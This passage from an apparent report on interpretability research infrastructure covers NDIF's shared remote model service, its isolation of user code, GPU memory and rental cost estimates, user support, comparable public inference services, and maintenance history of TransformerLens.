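The first person to use a model can wait a long time for it to load. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 70B took 44 seconds to load on the local machine. At the same rate per gigabyte, Llama 3.1 405B would take about four minutes, and longer if the server had to download it first. Loading one large model may also mean removing another that someone planned to use later. People running a class or a scheduled experiment therefore need a way to reserve a model, and the server's dashboard has a scheduling function.

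### Sharing a model safely

Strangers who share a model can harm each other by accident or on purpose. One person's code might change the model's parameters, giving later users slightly wrong results with no error message. It might also read another user's data, or use up the memory and crash the model. The host also has to protect its machines from the code users send.

Anthropic's Garcon avoided most of these problems by giving each user their own copy of the model, to which they could attach any code they liked. This was reasonable inside one company, where the users were colleagues, but it would be very expensive on a public service. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 405B, at about 810 gigabytes each, would need more than 8 terabytes of GPU memory.

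Petals took the opposite approach and kept researchers' code off the shared machines. The hosts received only activations, which they processed like any others. This design led to the slow transfers described above.

#### What the graph protected

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that the intervention graph made it possible to run researchers' experiments on a shared copy of a model. They considered Garcon unsafe to share because it accepted arbitrary code. NDIF instead accepted a graph of operations that the server supported. The edits in a graph applied only to one run and left the model's original computation unchanged.

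The argument is sound but limited. A server can check a list of operations more thoroughly than anyone can check an arbitrary program, because it can inspect each operation before running any of them, and a list of tensor operations doesn't need to include opening a file or contacting another computer.

A graph can still need more memory than the GPU has, or repeat a calculation for hours. nnsight supported 217 tensor operations as well as training loops, and each addition gave the developers more to check. The protection also depended on the server rejecting anything not on its list.

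#### From graphs back to code

nnsight now sends Python code instead of a graph. An earlier form of this method sent bytecode, the compact instructions that Python produces from a program. Bytecode differs between versions of Python, so a user with version 3.10 could have trouble with a server running 3.11. Version 0.5.16 switched to sending the source code itself to fix this, according to NNsight (2026).

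This removes the main difference from Garcon. The paper's reasoning about graphs is still correct, but nnsight no longer works that way, so NDIF can't rely on that reasoning as a reason to think sharing is safe. Safety now depends on the environment the code runs in.

One layer of protection is a list of permitted Python modules, which are packages of ready-made functions. NDIF includes such a list in the remote-execution part of its technical guide to nnsight. The list keeps most users away from functions they have no reason to call on a shared server, and it prevents many accidents. It is weaker against a determined attacker, because Python is flexible and programmers have often found ways around such restrictions.

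A shared service can also isolate users' code from the model. According to the documentation for version 0.1.3 of NDIF's server, released in November 2026, the server divides requests into trusted and untrusted ones. Code from a trusted request runs in the same process as the model, next to the parameters. With the right setting, code from each untrusted request runs in a new, separate process. A crash in that process need not bring down the model, and nothing left in its memory can affect the next user.

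The same documentation warns that this separation is "not a security boundary". Two processes on one machine may still have access to the same files and network, so operators can't count on it to stop someone who is trying to break out. For a stronger barrier, operators can run untrusted code in a locked-down container or virtual machine with no network access and as few permissions as possible. Stronger separation makes it harder to move activations between the model and the user's code, which may slow experiments.

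Neither measure stops a job from using too much of a shared resource, so a service needs limits on running time, memory and the size of results. It also needs user accounts so that the operator can trace a problem to a user and withdraw that user's access. NDIF's public service requires each user to register for a key.

| Design | Where the researcher's code runs | What the host accepts | Copies of the model |
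|---|---|---|---|
| Garcon | With the model | Any code | One for each user |
| Petals | On the researcher's machine | Activations | Shared, spread over many hosts |
| NDIF in the ICLR 2025 paper | With the model | A graph of known operations | Shared |
| NDIF's server in late 2026 | With the model or in a separate process | Python code | Shared |

The current design seems reasonable for a service whose users are registered academics working on open-weight models. Nobody gains much by stealing parameters that anyone can download, and most of the danger comes from mistakes. The same protections would be too weak for a company's secret model, because a single break-out could expose the parameters permanently. Anyone hosting closed models would have more reason to return to something like the intervention graph, even though researchers could express fewer experiments with it.

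Changes to a shared model need a separate check because they can damage research without anyone noticing. An operator can run a fixed prompt every hour and compare the logits with stored values. Researchers can also include an unpatched run in each request and confirm that it gives the usual result.

### Models with restricted licences

Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, are gated, meaning users must accept a licence or get the developer's approval before downloading them. A service that let anyone experiment on a gated model would give people access that the developer had not granted.

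NDIF uses Hugging Face's existing permissions to control who can use gated models. To prepare a request, nnsight has to download the model's configuration from Hugging Face, and for a gated model this works only if the developer has approved the user's account. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present this as a natural way to enforce the restriction. It also means NDIF doesn't have to negotiate with each developer or keep its own list of approved users.

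The check runs on the user's side, before the request reaches NDIF. This works well for people who use nnsight normally, but a host with strict legal obligations should also confirm on the server that the user has permission. Licences can also differ in what they allow a host to do, so the operator has to read each one before offering the model.

### Workbench, for people who don't write code

NDIF also offers Workbench, a website where people can run experiments on its models. NDIF describes it as an interface for exploratory analysis that uses both nnsight and the remote service. A student can use it to try a technique on a large model without installing Python, and a researcher can use it to look for something interesting before writing a full experiment.

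Workbench's web server prepares the nnsight request and sends it to NDIF. According to Fiotto-Kaufman, the developers changed nnsight in April 2026 so that Workbench could show a user the first response from NDIF immediately, while the job was still waiting or running. The change matters more in a browser than in a notebook, because a visitor who sees a blank page for ten seconds may assume the site is broken.

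A website of this kind is also easier to protect. If visitors can choose only a model, a prompt and one of a few analyses, they never send any code, so an operator could open the site to the public while reserving programming access for registered researchers. However, visitors can run only the experiments already built into the site.

### Hosting a private copy of the server

The software behind NDIF is open source, so a laboratory can run its own service, as the German pilot at Ansbach did. A laboratory might do this because its researchers aren't eligible to use NDIF's service, its prompts contain confidential data, or it wants a model that NDIF doesn't host.

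NDIF documents three ways to install the server, all of which need an Nvidia GPU:

- A ready-made Docker image starts every necessary part with one command. Docker packages software with everything it needs to run.
- Docker Compose builds the server from its source code as a group of separate containers. It adds a database of user keys, a dashboard and monitoring tools.
- A Python package runs the server directly on the machine, without Docker.

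Researchers then change one line of their nnsight settings so that `remote=True` sends experiments to the laboratory's server instead of NDIF's. Their other code stays the same, and they don't need a key if the server has no accounts.

The defaults suit one person working alone. Without user accounts, the server normally treats every request as trusted and runs its code inside the model's process. A trusted request can also load a model that comes with its own code, which the server will run. The example Docker command therefore starts a server that accepts connections only from the same machine, and NDIF tells operators to set up accounts before anyone else can reach the server.

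Besides accounts, a shared service needs a setting that runs untrusted code in a separate process. This setting is on by default in the Compose version but not in the other two. A laboratory that installed the ready-made image, added accounts and opened it to a department could easily believe that its users were isolated from one another when they weren't. The Compose version is the better starting point for a group, although NDIF describes it as the development version. Its usual command for applying a code change also restarts the whole system and unloads every model.

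A small group of colleagues on a private network can accept more risk than the operator of a public service. Whoever runs the server should still decide in advance who may load models, how long a job may run and what happens to saved results. They should also test the installation with two accounts at once. One account applies a large change to a layer while the other repeatedly runs the same prompt with no changes to the model. If the second account's logits change, the server isn't ready to share.

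## Budgeting the hardware, staff and user support of a service

A laboratory can install NDIF's server on a machine it already owns and ask a student to look after it, but a national service needs machines that run continuously, engineers to repair them and people to answer users' questions. NDIF is a good example for estimating these costs because it lists its staff and hardware publicly, and NSF announced the size of its grant.

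### The grant and the team

NSF's $9 million grant for NDIF averages $2.25 million a year from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF commits the money in instalments, which it calls obligations. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists $6,191,643 in obligations by 12 August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start. That was 69% of the announced total about a third of the way through the grant, and NSF may have committed more since. The figure doesn't show how fast NDIF is spending, because a university can hold committed money for later years.

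The grant covers the shared computing service, the nnsight library and a national training programme. In March 2026, NDIF's team page listed a director and four other lead investigators, three software engineers and a technical outreach manager. Its eleven outside advisers included an assistant director of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), the centre at the University of Illinois that runs Delta. NDIF's *Get Involved* listed no open staff jobs, and NDIF expected future openings to be for students.

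Judging by job titles, only the engineers and the outreach manager seem to work mainly on NDIF. NDIF doesn't publish salaries, so suppose for illustration that each of these four people costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and university overheads. Together they would cost $800,000 a year, leaving $1.45 million for the investigators' time, students, workshops and any hardware the grant has to pay for.

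### How much memory a model needs

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one node (a single server) with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. Memory determines which models they can host. A service needs enough for

parameters × bytes per parameter + tokens in progress × bytes per token + whatever users save.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes of GPU memory. A node with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, or 141 per GPU. Loading the model leaves 318 gigabytes free, or about 40 per GPU.

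The second term is mostly the KV cache, the engine's store of attention keys and values. This model has 126 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, so each token takes up

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 megabytes,

where one 2 counts the key and the value and the other is the bytes per number. Eight users with texts of 16,000 tokens each would need about 66 gigabytes. The node can hold that and still leave room for large experiments.

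Smaller models fit on the cheaper nodes. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on four A40s, which have 192 gigabytes in total. The 8-billion-parameter version needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a single A40.

The H200 node can't hold all of NDIF's largest models at once. NDIF labels Llama 3.1 70B and 8B "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and labels Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 "warm". DeepSeek R1 needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and Llama 3.1 405B needs 810. The total of 1,481 gigabytes exceeds the node's memory, so one of the two has to stay on disk while researchers use the other.

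### Models that have outgrown the node

In 2024, a node that could hold Llama 3.1 405B could hold one of the largest open-weight models. Today's largest are several times that size. According to Shepparton News, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each have 1.6 trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, and NVIDIA recommends data-centre-scale hardware to run it. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open model in August 2026.

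This table counts only the memory for parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes | Eight-H200 nodes | Memory at 1 byte | Eight-H200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 0.81 TB | 1 | 0.41 TB | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 1.10 TB | 1, with almost no room left | 0.55 TB | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1.34 TB | 2 | 0.67 TB | 1 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2.00 TB | 2 | 1.00 TB | 1 |
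| DeepSeek V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 3.20 TB | 3 | 1.60 TB | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 4.80 TB | 5 | 2.40 TB | 3 |

A trillion-parameter model fits on one node at one byte per parameter but leaves only 128 gigabytes of memory, or 16 per GPU, for everything else. A job that saved 13 gigabytes of activations, like the batch of 32 prompts in the previous section, could nearly fill the 16 gigabytes left on one GPU. Even at half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max would need 1.2 terabytes, slightly more than the node has.

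Qwen3.8-Max uses only 95 billion of its parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may go to different networks.

If an operator lowers a model's precision from two bytes per parameter to one, its activations also change slightly, so researchers study a slightly different network from the one the developer released. This problem doesn't arise when the developer released the model at one byte per parameter, as DeepSeek did with R1.

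Newer nodes have more memory. A node with eight B300 GPUs has 2,160 gigabytes, enough for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model but not for Qwen3.8-Max. At one byte per parameter, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model leaves 560 gigabytes free. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, charges $150.40 an hour for this node, 2.3 times its price for eight H200s.

NDIF's stated purpose is to host the largest open models, but its listed hardware can no longer do that. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to study. Some models made partly for research still fit. One is Trinity Large, which VentureBeat describes as a 400-billion-parameter model that the U.S. company Arcee released in 2026, along with a checkpoint from before the model learned to follow instructions. Users of the German pilot asked mainly for modern compact models. A new service could reasonably start with one node for models of about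 400 billion parameters and add a second when users show that they need larger ones.

### A year's rent for one node

A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping eight GPUs on all year takes 70,080 GPU-hours. On 4 December 2026, CoreWeave charged $8.14 per GPU-hour for H200s on demand, which comes to

70,080 × $8.14 ≈ $570,000.

Other prices give quite different totals. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists rates for GPUs that customers book and pay for in advance. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives the median price across cloud providers in November. "Spot" GPUs are cheap because the provider can take them back when another customer wants them.

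| Way of renting | Price per H200-hour | Eight H200s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, on demand | $8.14 | $570,000 |
| AWS, booked in advance | $5.97–$6.87 | $418,000–$481,000 |
| Sarı's median, on demand | $4.61 | $323,000 |
| CoreWeave, spot | $2.96 | $207,000 |

A service that people expect to be running can't depend on spot machines. AWS's bookings last from a day to several weeks, so an operator would have to renew them all year and hope capacity was available each time. Sarı's individual prices range from $2.09 to $13.78, and an operator has to check whether a cheap offer includes eight GPUs in one server, with connections fast enough to split a model across them. The CoreWeave price is therefore a cautious basis for a budget, and a long contract should cost less.

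Prices have also been rising, so a team that wrote a four-year budget at 2025 prices would already be short. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed the same kind of node at $50.44 an hour in December 2025 and $65.12 a year later, a 29% increase that adds about $129,000 to a year's rent. AWS raised the price of one of its eight-H200 machines from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour early in 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, and by August it charged $47.76.

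Finding GPUs to rent can also be difficult. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, describes how hard it is to rent a cluster. In Sarı's November data, providers marked only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as available. Many of the other listings gave no stock status, so the real shares may be higher.

CoreWeave doesn't list A40s, but it rents out the newer L40, which has the same 48 gigabytes of memory, for $2.65 an hour. Renting 24 L40s would cost about $557,000 a year, probably more than the older A40s are worth. This would bring the yearly cost of renting equivalents of all NDIF's GPUs to about $1.13 million. With the assumed $800,000 for staff, the total would be $1.93 million, leaving about $320,000 of an average year's grant for everything else.

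Storage costs much less. Suppose a service keeps 100 models on disk, averaging 500 gigabytes each, so that users can load them on request. At CoreWeave's price of seven cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $42,000 a year.

### What idle time costs

An operator pays the same rent for a node whether or not anyone runs an experiment, so each hour of use costs the hourly rent divided by the fraction of time the node is in use. At a rent of $65.12 an hour, an hour of use costs $130 if the node is busy half the time, $651 if it is busy 10% of the time, and $1,302 if it is busy 5% of the time.

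A shared service can be idle for most of the day and still cost no more than separate rentals, because researchers who rent their own machines also leave them idle. Suppose a researcher rents a node for six hours at $65.12 an hour, spends most of the time writing code and looking at results, and uses the GPUs for 20 minutes. The bill is 6 × $65.12 = $391. A shared node costs $1,563 a day, the same as four such rentals, so it is cheaper if more than four such researchers use it each day. Four would keep it busy for only 80 minutes, or 5.6% of the day.

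A funder should ask how many hours of separate rental a service replaces, as well as how busy its GPUs are. Those hours count only if the researchers would otherwise have rented the same kind of node. If most of them run GPT-2, which works on a laptop, the service replaces almost no rental.

Switching a node off outside a 40-hour week cuts its cost from $570,000 a year to about $135,000. However, researchers often work in the evenings and at weekends, especially before conference deadlines, and the provider may have no machine free when the operator needs one again on Monday morning. A better compromise is to keep the smaller models available all the time and load the largest ones at announced hours.

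### When a supercomputer centre supplies the machines

NDIF runs on machines at NCSA, so it doesn't have to rent GPUs from a company. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes the partnership with NCSA as part of the project from the start. The original plan was to use DeltaAI, a newer cluster than Delta. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* said DeltaAI would triple the centre's AI computing capacity. NSF was still linking NDIF with DeltaAI in 2026, although the H200 and A40 nodes listed on NDIF's website belong to Delta.

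Neither NSF nor NDIF has published what the machines cost or which budget paid for them. According to HigherGov's record, Northeastern plans no subawards (payments from the grant to partner institutions), so NDIF probably doesn't pay the University of Illinois rent from this award. Without that rent, up to $1.13 million a year, at the rental prices above, would be available for engineers and training.

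The public still gives up the research that other scientists could do on those GPUs while NDIF has them. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says NDIF also draws on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and software. NAIRR supported more than 600 research teams in its first two years, and many of them want GPUs too.

A centre also provides a building, power, cooling, networking and staff who replace broken parts, but the service has to work with the machines the centre has. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists nodes with four GPUs of 96 gigabytes each, or 384 gigabytes per node. Llama 3.1 405B would need three nodes at two bytes per parameter, and Qwen3.8-Max would need seven at one byte. DeltaAI has enough memory for either, with 132 nodes for NSF and NAIRR users, but permanently reserving seven for a single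 model would take about 5% of those nodes. DeltaAI's processors also use the ARM design, so the operator would need versions of all the server's software built for ARM.

A team planning a service should get written answers from the centre on a few points before it relies on donated machines:

- whether the service can keep a model loaded all the time, or has to give the GPUs back after each job
- how much notice the centre gives before maintenance
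- who replaces a failed node, and how soon
- whether the allocation lasts as long as the grant.

### User support as a job

#### Accounts and eligibility

To start using NDIF, a researcher installs nnsight, registers for a key and opens a ready-made browser notebook, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. NDIF planned to create accounts through CILogon, which lets people sign in with their university username and password. The university confirms who they are, so NDIF's staff don't have to check identity documents.

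Staff still have to decide unclear cases of eligibility. For example, a student in Brazil qualifies for NDIF by writing a paper with a U.S. collaborator, but staff have to decide what counts as evidence of the collaboration and what happens to the account after the paper is published. Users of gated models also need approval on Hugging Face, and many will ask NDIF for help when they don't receive it.

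#### Documentation and questions

Tutorial notebooks can stop working when nnsight, PyTorch or Hugging Face changes, so staff have to rerun them after each release, as they would rerun tests. Automatic runs can detect crashes, but a person, or a coding agent that a person supervises, still has to correct outdated explanations.

NDIF answers many questions on its Discord chat server, which has more than 1,200 members. If 1% of members asked a question each working day and each answer took 20 minutes, support would take four hours a day, half of one person's job. Experienced users can answer some questions. Coding agents can answer others if the documentation is accurate, but they can't see why a job is stuck in NDIF's queue.

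Supporting users gets harder as a service reaches people outside machine learning. NDIF presented its tools at a neuroscience conference by comparing interventions to lesion studies, in which scientists examine how damage to part of a brain affects behaviour. Neuroscientists may understand that kind of experiment immediately but still need help installing a Python package.

#### Workshops and 63 universities

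The grant's training programme includes online modules, course materials and in-person workshops around the country. NDIF is partnering with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges. Northeastern University plans for students who attend the workshops to become experts at their own institutions and help people there.

Training students to share the work is sensible, because one outreach manager can't support 63 campuses directly. Spending an hour a month on each would take about 40% of a full-time job, not counting workshops. But students graduate, so the programme has to keep training new ones.

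The abstracts for NAIRR's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Annual Meeting* (2026) illustrate the preparation a workshop takes. One tutorial covered ways to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, including activation editing, on open models hosted with NAIRR resources. Its instructors planned to email access instructions about a week ahead and offer a ready-made environment to people who needed one. They also kept the exercises small so that participants could repeat them later on limited allocations. In another tutorial, staff offered live help with logging in.

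A class also puts an unusual load on a service. If 30 students each start a 60-run patching sweep within the same minute, the service receives 1,800 requests, or 30 if each student sends the sweep as one batch.

#### A national support budget

NSF is now paying separately for this kind of work across NAIRR. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Its staff will run a common portal, write documentation, train users, answer their questions and coordinate the organisations that provide computing.

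The award is $7 million a year, about three times NDIF's average annual grant. The new centre has a much broader task, since NAIRR's pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. NDIF could save effort by using the centre's accounts, general training and help desk, but NDIF's own staff would still have to handle questions about layers, hooks and failed interventions.

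### Outages and missing usage figures

Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays. NDIF lists three engineers, and they also develop the software. A team of that size can fix faults during working hours and perhaps answer emergency alerts at night, but it can't promise round-the-clock support.

An operator can choose a realistic uptime target and publish it. A service that is up 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, and at 95% it is down for 438. Many researchers could tolerate 95% if the outages were short and planned, but an 18-day failure before a conference deadline, which also amounts to about 5% of a year, could prevent them from submitting a paper.

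NDIF lists only one node large enough for its biggest models, so a fault there would probably make those models unavailable until someone repaired the node. A second node would solve the problem but double the rent. Keeping a smaller model ready on the A40s would cost less and at least let users continue testing their code.

NDIF's status page lists its hosted models, but its public pages give no figures for uptime, active users, requests or the share of time its GPUs are busy. NDIF reports more than 110 papers by researchers who used NDIF or nnsight. That suggests the software is useful, but nnsight also runs locally, so some of those researchers may not have needed the service.

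A publicly funded service could publish a few figures every month without much work: how many people ran a job, how long the median job waited, how many GPU-hours each model used and how long the service was down. Without these figures, a funder can't calculate the cost of a useful hour or tell whether a second H200 node would help more than a fourth engineer.

### Public services that return only text

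Other public institutions have started to host language models for scientists. The Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, runs the largest comparable inference service, which it first deployed in 2025. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) announced the service's public launch in May.

ALCF's users send prompts through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so software written for a commercial model needs few changes. They sign in with their own institutions' credentials, and researchers at eight other national laboratories use the service. The service runs on a cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs and on a machine from SambaNova, which makes specialised AI hardware.

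During the first deployment, dozens of users sent millions of requests. In one evaluation, researchers sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40% sooner than they would have by setting up each model by hand. Like NDIF, ALCF gives no uptime figure in its description of the service.

NIST, the U.S. standards agency, is testing a smaller service for its own staff. Its *On-Premises AI Research Chat Pilot (RChat)* offers a chat page and a programming interface, so staff can use language models without sending data outside the organisation or running out of paid tokens. NIST plans to track usage during the pilot to find out whether people want it.

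Neither project describes a way to read or change activations, so researchers couldn't use either for the John and Mary patching experiment. Like NDIF, both have the advantage that the operator can keep an open-weight model unchanged for as long as a study lasts, whereas a company may update the model behind its commercial chatbot without notice.

A text-only service is easier to run. Users send text instead of code, so the operator needs no separate environment to contain their programs. The operator can also use a standard inference engine at full speed, and can replace the hardware without breaking anyone's experiment as long as it keeps serving the same model. Because scientists in many fields need text generation, the machines are more likely to stay busy.

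An interpretability team could build on such a service by adding a small set of fast operations, such as saving one layer's activations or adding a steering vector, to the engine on the centre's GPUs. The centre would look after the machines, accounts and ordinary requests. This could give researchers access to more models for much less money than a second national service, but it would not replace NDIF for exploratory work, and the team would have to persuade the centre to accept the extra maintenance.

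### When researchers should rent their own GPUs

A funder could also give researchers money to rent GPUs. At Sarı's median price, $2.25 million would buy about 488,000 H200-hours a year, enough to run seven eight-GPU nodes continuously. If 200 researchers shared that time equally, each would get about 305 hours a year on a full node.

Renting suits people who work with small and medium-sized models. An RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can hold Llama 3.1 8B and rents for a median of $0.48 an hour, so 40 hours of experiments would cost about $19. Llama 3.1 70B needs two H200s, at about $9.22 an hour. Researchers who rent can run any code, keep their data private and choose their own software versions. They also don't have to queue or meet a service's eligibility rules.

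Renting is less convenient for the largest models. The researcher has to find a free node, download 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B and split the model across eight GPUs before the first experiment. At one gigabyte a second, the download alone takes 13.5 minutes and costs about $15 in rent at CoreWeave's price. Coding agents can do much of the set-up, but the researcher pays for the node while they work, and pays again each time the node starts with an empty disk.

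The case for renting also looks weaker if a supercomputer centre already supplies the service's machines. In that case, NDIF's grant pays mostly for people, software and training, none of which a researcher gets by renting a GPU. nnsight is useful on rented machines too, so if a funder moved the whole budget into GPU vouchers, it would have nobody to maintain software that many voucher holders would want to use.

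A researcher with a modest budget who plans to run experiments for hours at a time is usually better off renting hardware for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. A shared service makes more sense for classes, for students with no budget, and for much larger models that many people use briefly.

Groups can also combine the two. A laboratory could book an AWS node with eight H200s for one week, install NDIF's server and let all its members work on Llama 3.1 405B. At $47.76 an hour, the week would cost $8,024, or about $800 each for ten people. They would have to prepare their code on a small model first, because time spent fixing bugs would use up part of the booked week.

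## Keeping a library working after its release

Maintaining an interpretability library has no fixed end date, because other people keep changing the models and software it depends on. These changes can break the library even if nobody touches its code.

### Jobs that keep coming back

| Job | What triggers it | What users notice if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding model families | A developer publishes a new open-weight architecture | Requests pile up, and researchers stay with older models |
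| Following PyTorch, Transformers and Python | A new version changes a name, a default or the shape of an output | Installation fails, or old code returns different activations |
| Following vLLM | The engine changes how it arranges a batch or its stored keys and values | Users have to keep an old engine, which can't run newer models |
| Fixing bugs | A user reports a crash or a wrong value | Researchers write private workarounds, or publish wrong results |
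| Reviewing contributions | Someone submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code | Volunteers wait for months and give up |
| Updating documentation | Any change to the interface | Tutorials crash or describe functions that users don't have |
| Helping people migrate | Maintainers remove or rename something | Users stay on an old version that nobody fixes |

Changes in the software a library depends on are more dangerous for research than a missing model, which is annoying but obvious. After such a change, old code may keep running but return something different, as happened when Hugging Face stopped wrapping layer outputs in a tuple.

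Some of a library's documentation is outside its maintainers' control. TransformerLens sends beginners to tutorials from ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. If the maintainers rename a hook, the course's authors have to change the exercises that use it, unless the old name still works.

### Following Hugging Face's changes

TransformerBridge, nnsight and nnterp all run model code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, so changes to that library cause much of their maintenance work. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three versions in four days: 5.21.0 on 26 October, then 5.21.1 and 5.22.0 on 29 October.

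Those versions added at least seven models. Several handle speech or scanned documents, and few interpretability researchers will ask for them. Researchers are more likely to ask for Flint, a language model from the company Recursive. Most of Flint's layers attend only to the current token and the previous 512, while the rest attend to the whole text and don't encode word order. The first two layers are ordinary, and each later layer sends a token to 6 of 256 small networks plus one that all tokens share. A library that adds Flint has to implement all of these features correctly.

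The notes for Transformers 5.21.0 also list four breaking changes, which may force other developers to edit their code. The rise in the minimum Python version to 3.11 is listed separately, further down, among the bug fixes and improvements. nnsight 0.8.4 still comes in a build for Python 3.10, but anyone using that build has to upgrade Python before moving to the newest Transformers.

Hugging Face announced Transformers 5.21.1 with the message "We broke remote code loading in vllm, this fixes it sorry everyone!" Remote code is model code that a developer distributes with the model instead of adding it to Transformers. The fix was quick, but the maintainer of a vLLM plugin could easily have spent a day looking for the fault in their own plugin.

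Major versions take more work. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* describe the first major release in five years, with 1,200 commits (saved sets of code changes) since the previous minor version. TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the project's repository from about September 2026, shows some of the adjustments that followed:

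- Hugging Face had changed how a tokenizer turns a batch of tokens back into text, so contributors edited the library and its example notebooks.
- A setting that controls how some models encode word order had moved to a new place in the configuration.
- Mixture-of-experts models returned their routing scores in a more compact shape.
- The old environment variable for choosing a download folder no longer existed.

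The contributors also kept the library working with version 4 of Transformers. This work added no features for users, so it is hard to make appealing in a grant application.

### TransformerLens from 2022 to version 3.0

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 and later stepped away from it. Joseph Bloom, a research engineer with independent funding, became one of two maintainers. In late March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over as the primary maintainer, and Meyer started part-time in April.

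Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* having almost 15 years of experience as a software engineer and none as a researcher. The engineering experience was useful because the project had several of the problems in the table above. Many pull requests had waited a long time for a reply. In the first month, Meyer and the other contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people.

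Users could read about functions on the documentation website before the installable package contained them, because every accepted change went into the main branch of the code and triggered a rebuild of the site. Meyer created a separate development branch and updated the main one only for releases.

Earlier maintainers had also renamed and removed parts of the interface during the 1.x series, so a project written for version 1.0 might fail on 1.17. Meyer found several such cases while updating old demonstrations and decided that a full search wasn't worth the time. The project moved to version 2.0 and adopted semantic versioning, a convention in which the last part of the version number goes up for a bug fix, the middle part for an addition, and the first part whenever the maintainers remove anything.

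Releases came often after that. The *transformer-lens* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for small computers, lists 25 releases between early June 2024 and 19 June 2025, or about one every two weeks.

#### The 2025 appeal

The harder problem was that the old design required contributors to rebuild each new architecture inside the library. Meyer had a working proof of concept for TransformerBridge by the 2025 funding appeal. The Manifund budget was $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor Meyer mentored. The full goal of $30,000 would let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025.

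At that rate, a year of Meyer's time would cost $60,000. The open-source data-cleaning project OpenRefine budgets $140,000–160,000 a year for a general-purpose developer, according to its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026). Meyer may have had other income, so $60,000 is a poor guide to what a replacement would cost.

Meyer later reported that the project had released a beta version and had funding for full-time development through the end of the year. The beta covered about 90% of version 2's uses and could in theory load almost 5,000 models, up from 200. Meyer kept it in beta until it could do everything version 2 did.

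Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, started following the redesign in summer 2025 and began contributing that autumn. Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April, while Meyer remained available to answer questions.

#### Planned and actual dates

Meyer and Larson each published a roadmap with a new major version, so readers can check their estimates. Some of the dates are approximate.

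| Plan | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A tool to compare new models' logits with Hugging Face's | About August 2024 | Version 3.0 included a larger verification suite, in April 2026 |
| A way to support a wide range of models | About May 2025 | TransformerBridge, in April 2026 |
| A beta of TransformerBridge | Two months after the 2025 appeal | Released, but Manifund gives no exact date |
| Loading a model onto several GPUs with TransformerBridge | Mid-July 2026 | Merged in about August 2026 |

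The redesign took about a year longer than planned in the 2024 roadmap. Meyer knew then that the problem was hard. The roadmap listed three possible solutions, and Meyer predicted that none of them would be the answer. One of the three was a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models, which is the approach TransformerBridge takes.

The decision to match all of version 2 before release caused part of the delay. A new library could have been released with 90% of the features, but years of notebooks, courses and published experiments already used TransformerLens. Since the release, Larson has counted anything that worked in version 2 but fails in version 3, even through the compatibility layer, as a bug.

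Between April and about September, contributors added loading across several GPUs and a new analysis tool, JacobianLens, and fixed problems in individual adapters. The maintainers were slower to update the project's introductory page. In mid-2026, its first lines named Meyer and Larson as maintainers, but its credits still named only Meyer.

### How adapters changed the work

Under the old design, adding support for a new model family could involve many people. Support for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models took at least three pull requests and six people, according to the copy of the TransformerLens repository. Much of the last pull request consists of fixes to formatting, type annotations and notebooks, and changes to make the work compatible with version 3.

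An adapter takes less work to write, because Hugging Face's code still does the main calculation. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each adapter to provide the model's settings, a map from the standard names to the model's parts, and rules for reshaping its weights.

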